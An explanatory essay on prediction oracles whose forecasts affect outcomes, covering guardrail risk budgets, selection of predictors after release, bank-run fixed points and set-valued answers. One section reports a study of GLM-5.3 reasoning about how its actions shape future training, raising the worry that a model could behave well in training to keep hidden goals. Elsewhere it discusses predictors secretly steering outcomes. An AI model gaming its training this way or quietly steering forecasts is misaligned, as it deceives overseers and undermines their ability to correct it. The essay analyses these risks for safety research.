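The assumption about the guardrail is demanding because the guardrail checks one answer at a time, and small risks add up. If it allows any answer that raises the log-odds of harm by less than 0.1, 100 answers that each add 0.05 could together raise the chance of harm from 1% to 60%. Bengio and colleagues suggest giving the system a total risk budget and dividing it among the answers.

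### What the argument leaves out

The argument excludes honest mistakes and misuse, as well as questions designed to trick the predictor, agents that people build from it, and groups of interacting predictors. It also doesn't help designers decide which events count as harmful, and it doesn't fully deal with knowledge that the network has but can't express in words.

The bound also covers only harm that can be predicted from the posterior. If the data contain no sign that a forecast could cause a bank run, a predictor whose forecasts cause one doesn't count as dangerous. Excluding interacting predictors leaves a serious gap for economic advice, because banks, ministries and investors would probably consult several systems and react to one another's forecasts.

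### Selection after release

The bound applies to a single training run. Once people act on the answers, the results can enter the next dataset, and developers and customers decide which predictors to keep. A stake in outcomes might return through the data or these choices.

Bengio and colleagues allow later results into a larger dataset for a new run, but only as ordinary records. They answer the worry about data by arguing that the current predictor can't gain from influencing that dataset, because its own training uses the fixed one. The argument holds in the strike example. If one version always announced 0.167, the next would train on records in which strikes followed 23.3% of those announcements, and would learn one more point on the reaction function. Neither version would have been rewarded for making strikes rarer.

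The new data may still mislead, as they misled the finance ministry about abolishing its tax credit. Earlier answers can therefore have lasting effects even if no version of the predictor prefers those effects.

Choosing between predictors is harder to make safe, because a version that steers outcomes can have the best record. The training rules forbid developers to use errors made after release when choosing which versions to keep. Taken strictly, the rules also forbid the sensible precaution of discarding any version whose forecasts were followed by a disaster. Repeating that precaution often enough would favour predictors that steer people away from disasters, perhaps by giving false reassurance.

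Customers are under no such rule, and Bengio and colleagues do not discuss selection by customers or markets. Their bound does limit the risk from a single choice. Suppose developers train 1,000 predictors separately, each with at most a one-in-a-million chance of being dangerous, and customers keep their favourite. The chance that at least one of the 1,000 is dangerous is at most one in a thousand, so the chance that the favourite is dangerous is also at most one in a thousand, however customers choose.

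The bound gives much less protection if developers choose repeatedly and build each generation from the models they chose from the last. Selection then becomes part of training, and nothing keeps C<sub>bad</sub> small. Starting every run from a new random network would prevent what the chosen models learned from carrying over, but developers might still copy their settings. The bound also doesn't cover mild steering. An oracle that announces 0.167 instead of 0.25 may never come near the limit for serious harm, yet it would beat honest oracles on the Brier score. The reply is therefore convincing about data, but avoiding selection depends on people following a rule that gives them little reason to do so.

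Ranking predictors differently would reduce this pressure. Treutlein and Hudson compare the oracle with an imaginary expert who knows what the oracle announced and forecasts the same event without affecting it. With the Brier score, the oracle's average shortfall against this expert is just the penalty for error, so ranking predictors by that shortfall would favour honesty. This ranking requires many similar events, as does the score that Boeken and colleagues propose. Customers would also have to prefer it to the simpler record of which forecasts came closest.

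### Models that think about their own training

A system might also take the outer loop into account without anyone selecting it for that. Højmark and Newman (2026) describe an example in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*. While reviewing transcripts of standard behavioural tests for the safety lab Apollo Research, they noticed that the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally considered how its actions might shape future models. Nobody had prompted it to, and the tests did not mention training. In some cases it reasoned that a bad action now could be reinforced and become more likely later, and it factored this into its decision.

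Højmark and Newman call this "update-aware reasoning". In their examples, the model seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted. They worry that a model with bad goals could reason the same way, behave well during training so that its goals survive, and pursue them afterwards.

The finding weakens one possible defence of oracles, that they won't consider their place in a training loop unless someone tells them about it. It is much weaker evidence about a pure predictor. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the reasoning developed during reinforcement learning, from elaborate thinking about how to earn rewards. OpenAI has also observed elaborate reasoning about tests and training in models near the end of reinforcement learning. LawZero's design excludes that kind of training.

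A predictor can know about the loop without having a stake in it. If asked, a good predictor should be able to say how its answer might affect the next version, just as it should be able to say how a forecast would affect dockworkers. The warning sign in GLM-5.3 is that the model used this knowledge to decide how to act. LawZero's predictor would keep no memory between questions, which makes some long plans harder. But a predictor without memory could still follow a fixed habit, such as always understating one risk.

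Developers could save money by starting from an existing language model, but that model might already have learned to reason like GLM-5.3. Bengio and colleagues rule this out for the full design but suggest experiments that retrain such a model with their loss and their kind of records. Those experiments could show whether the new training removes update-aware reasoning or only stops the model from writing it down. Højmark and Newman recommend looking for this reasoning throughout training, because a check of the finished model might come too late.

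## Who chooses when several answers would each come true?

A predictor with no stake in the outcome may still find several forecasts that would each come true. For the newspaper's bank, correct forecasts of a 0.1 and a 0.9 chance of collapse have the same expected squared error, 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so the Brier score does not favor the forecast that leaves the bank likely to survive.

Other scoring rules can break the tie, but for reasons unrelated to the bank. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that, among correct forecasts of a yes-or-no event, a strictly proper rule always gives the best score to the highest or the lowest, never to one in between such as 0.6. Which of the two scores best depends on the shape of the rule. The exponential rule that made the strike forecast nearly honest would give 0.9 the best score here, because it gives higher scores to honest forecasts of likely events. Developers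 who adopted it to get more honest answers would also have unintentionally chosen the bank run.

### Two correct forecasts for one bank

Diamond and Dybvig (1983), in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity*, explained why a healthy bank can have two such outcomes. Depositors may withdraw their money at any time, but the bank has put it into investments that pay well only if held to maturity.

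*Banks and Liquidity Creation* (Diamond, 2007) gives a numerical version. A hundred people deposit $1 each. The bank's investments are worth $1 per deposit if it sells them early and $2 if it waits. It promises $1.28 to anyone who withdraws early and divides whatever is left among those who wait. Twenty-five depositors will need their money early, and the other 75 can wait if they think it worthwhile.

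| Forecast of early withdrawals | Left for each person who waits | What the other 75 do | Actual early withdrawals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $1.81 | Wait | 25% |
| 50% | $1.44 | Wait | 25% |
| 60% | $1.16 | Withdraw | 100% |
| 100% | Nothing | Withdraw | 100% |

The tipping point is a forecast of 56.25%. Forecasts of 25% and 100% are both exactly right, but at 100% the bank runs out of money after paying 78 people, and depositors do worse on average than if they had never used the bank. Runs also do wider damage. In the United States, the number of banks halved in three years after 1930, often because of runs, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2022* (2022).

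Diamond and Dybvig thought that almost anything people notice could change their expectations and start a bank run. Diamond gives the example of a newspaper story that a bank is doing badly. Even readers who know the story is false may withdraw their money, because they expect other readers to act on it. The same would be true of a famous oracle's forecast, so private doubts about the oracle would not protect the bank.

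Deposit insurance solves the problem by changing how people react. If the government guarantees deposits, the 75 have no reason to withdraw early, whatever they hear. The reaction function becomes flat at 25%, so a forecast of 100% no longer comes true. A bank could also prevent runs by paying only $1 for early withdrawals, but its depositors would do no better than if they had held the investments themselves. Or it could stop paying after 25 withdrawals, which works well only if it knows in advance how many people will need their money early.

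Diamond and Dybvig credited the institutions created since the Great Depression with preventing bank runs in the United States, though deposits above the insured limit remained exposed. According to an article from the Cato Institute, a think tank, the number of countries with explicit deposit insurance rose from 20 to 87 in the two decades after their paper. The increase reflects the idea's popularity rather than how well it worked.

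### Can an announcement do the same job?

A government would spend less if it announced that only 25% of depositors will withdraw, and the announcement comes true if everyone believes it. Palacio-Vera's model also suggests that when people mostly do what they expect others to do, a trusted forecaster can make a prediction come true by announcing it.

The objection is that a bank run remains possible after a reassuring announcement. Diamond and Dybvig distinguish between making a good outcome possible, which ordinary deposits already do, and making it the only possible outcome. A depositor who expects others to ignore the announcement still has good reason to withdraw, whereas under deposit insurance she doesn't. Depositors may well ignore the announcement if they think the government would say the same about a bank that was certain to fail.

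A later theory suggests that public announcements could even create the problem. *Lecture 3*, a university lecture on bank runs (Narayanan, 2026), presents work by Itay Goldstein and Ady Pauzner in which the multiple outcomes disappear because each depositor has slightly different information about the bank's investments and can't be sure what the others know. A run then happens only if the investments are bad enough. A public forecast that everyone trusted could bring back the multiple outcomes by giving all the depositors the same information.

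### Leaving the choice to the predictor

If developers do nothing, the starting point of stop-gradient training settles the matter: below 0.6 it leads to 0.1, and above 0.6 to 0.9. Oesterheld and colleagues see some safety in this, because the oracle doesn't select a fixed point to serve any goal. But if the first forecast were equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance of a bank run would average

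0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 42%.

An oracle that chose among such answers by accident would have no goal, but it would still be very dangerous to the bank. As with the stock-market oracle that always predicted a fall, nobody could tell from its record whether it had a hidden preference, and further training for accuracy would not remove one.

### A written rule about harm

Bengio and colleagues leave the choice to the scaffold and suggest several criteria, including how well the predictor is calibrated on old records and how close a forecast comes to remaining true once released. If no forecast would remain exactly true, the scaffold can release the one that comes closest. For the bank, 0.1 and 0.9 would both remain exactly true, and old records don't help choose between them. Of the suggested criteria, only a preference for less predicted harm distinguishes the two forecasts, and it favors 0.1.

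This rule is a goal, because it makes the system as a whole choose an answer for its effects, even though the predictor remains goal-free. Bengio and colleagues accept this, since they aim to keep such choices in code that people can read. Unlike a forecaster who tells reassuring lies, the system can only give answers that would come true, so it can pick 0.1 but not 0.02.

Someone still has to define harm. Suppose the bank is already insolvent, and a calm forecast would encourage new savers to deposit money they will lose next year. A rule that counts runs this month would yield 0.1, while one that counts savers' losses over five years might yield 0.9. Bengio and colleagues leave the definition to people, and say that a definition that could withstand strong optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They don't think the definition has to be perfect for their purposes,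 because it affects only the guardrail, not what the predictor learns.

The rule would also become a policy regime in Lucas's sense. If bankers knew that the oracle always published the calmest forecast available, they might take more risks, and the reaction function estimated before the rule existed would then be out of date.

### Answering with a set

Heitzig would remove the choice by having the oracle announce a set of probabilities. His example is a founder who asks how likely her start-up is to succeed. Investors read the answer too, and an optimistic one brings in money and effort. Forecasts of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would each come true if announced, though 0.8 is unstable, like the forecast of 0.6 in the bank example. If the oracle gives no answer, her chance is 0.4.

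Let C be the announced set and f(C) the chance of success once people have heard it. The empty set stands for no answer, and its f is 0.4. If we require only that f(C) lie inside C, the oracle still has to choose, because the set containing only 0.1 and the set containing only 0.9 both qualify. The full range from 0 to 1 always qualifies too, but it gives the founder no information.

Heitzig's stronger requirement allows for what people do with a set after they hear it. They may settle on some part of it, or ignore it altogether. The set should contain every chance that could result from such a reading, and no others:

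C = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C},

where C′ is any part of C, including the empty set.

We can call the right-hand side F(C). A larger set allows every reading a smaller one does, so enlarging C never removes anything from F(C). Bronisław Knaster and Alfred Tarski proved that any operation with this property has a set for which F(C) = C, and that one such set lies inside all the others. The oracle announces that smallest set. Unlike Brouwer's theorem, the Knaster–Tarski theorem doesn't require a continuous reaction, and it gives a single answer.

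It therefore gives an answer even to the bridge engineer, for whom no single forecast can be right. If she leaves the extra lane closed when she hears nothing, her smallest set contains just the two figures she needs, a 0.2 chance of a jam with the lane open and a 0.8 chance with it closed.

For the founder, the set must contain 0.4, since people may ignore the answer. If they settle on 0.4, her chance becomes 0.31, so the set must contain 0.31 too. Settling on 0.31 gives 0.23, then 0.17, then 0.14, and so on towards 0.1. The chain never reaches 0.8 or 0.9 because it starts below the unstable point.

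A set of separate numbers is awkward to report, so Heitzig also considers answers that must be intervals. He proves a simple result under two conditions. First, the chance must respond smoothly to single forecasts and never fall when the forecast rises. Second, announcing a range must never produce a chance outside those that the individual values in it would produce, a condition he calls "no overshoot". The answer is then the interval from the no-answer baseline to the fixed point that someone would reach by starting at the baseline and repeatedly revising the forecast. For the founder, this interval runs from 0.1 to 0.4.

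Heitzig's full version of the example breaks the no-overshoot condition, because announcing a wide range unsettles the founder and pulls her chance back towards 0.4. If the set doesn't have to be an interval, the smallest one is then a continuous stretch from 0.10 to about 0.26, plus scattered points above it. Requiring an interval still gives 0.1 to 0.4. When the announced range lies within those limits, his formula makes her chance a weighted average of 0.4 and a number between 0.1 and 0.31, so her chance stays within them too.

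### What the set depends on

The interval changes abruptly with the baseline. If both of Heitzig's conditions hold, different baselines give the founder these answers:

| Chance of success with no answer | Announced interval |
|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.10 to 0.40 |
| 0.79 | 0.10 to 0.79 |
| 0.81 | 0.81 to 0.90 |

A difference of two percentage points in the baseline turns a very uncertain answer into a confident endorsement. Yet nobody can observe the baseline when the oracle answers, so the predictor has to estimate it. Heitzig leaves open how to learn the effects of reports that the oracle never makes. His rule gives the oracle no choice of answer, but a predictor with a hidden preference could still influence the answer by raising its estimate of the baseline from 0.79 to 0.81. Preventing that still depends on how developers train the predictor.

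The set also affects the outcome. By Heitzig's formula, announcing 0.1 to 0.4 leaves the founder with a chance of about 0.22, just over half of what it would have been if she hadn't asked. That is consistent with Heitzig's aim, but the founder might reasonably have preferred no answer.

Heitzig offers an even-handed version that must include every forecast that would come true. It gives her a range of 0.1 to 0.9, which leaves her chance at about 0.41, but she learns almost nothing from it. He calls the choice between the two versions a real modelling decision. People would have to make that choice, but they could make it once, before they knew whose start-up or bank it would affect.

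The set can be too wide even when only one forecast would come true. On the bridge, where f(p) = 0.9 − 0.5p, that forecast is 0.6. But the set must include 0.9, in case drivers ignore the radio, and 0.45, the result if they believe a forecast of 0.9. The smallest interval that meets the no-overshoot condition is therefore 0.45 to 0.9. A forecast of 0.6 would be much more useful to a driver choosing a route.

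Ranges are more useful to a guardrail. Heitzig suggests that the guardrail could judge an answer by the top of its range of predicted harm, then release it, withhold it or refer it to a person. A wide range would make the system more cautious, which is what its designers want when they don't know how people will react.

### Giving people the list

The oracle could instead give a central bank official all three forecasts for the bank, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, and let her decide which to publish. She would then be knowingly steering the outcome. Unlike a written rule, she could take account of circumstances nobody had foreseen, such as evidence that the bank is insolvent, and others could hold her responsible.

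The list would be just as useful to an investor who had bet on the bank's failure. He could publish the forecast of a 90% chance of a run and be right. So access to the list would matter as much as the oracle's motives. Publishing the whole list wouldn't make the choice neutral either, because depositors who saw that a 90% chance of a run was possible might start one.

For the official, the list also contains a warning that no single forecast gives. A newspaper that published an accurate 0.1 would give no hint that 0.9 was equally possible. Once she knows, she can try to change the reactions before anyone publishes a figure, as governments did with deposit insurance. Suppose a guarantee weakened the depositors' response to

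f(p) = 0.08 + 0.2p.

The only correct forecast would then be 0.1, and neither she nor the oracle would have to choose. But someone must be able to pay for a guarantee, and Diamond and Dybvig thought the government was the natural provider because it can tax. The founder has no one to guarantee her start-up, so the choice between 0.1 and 0.9 remains.
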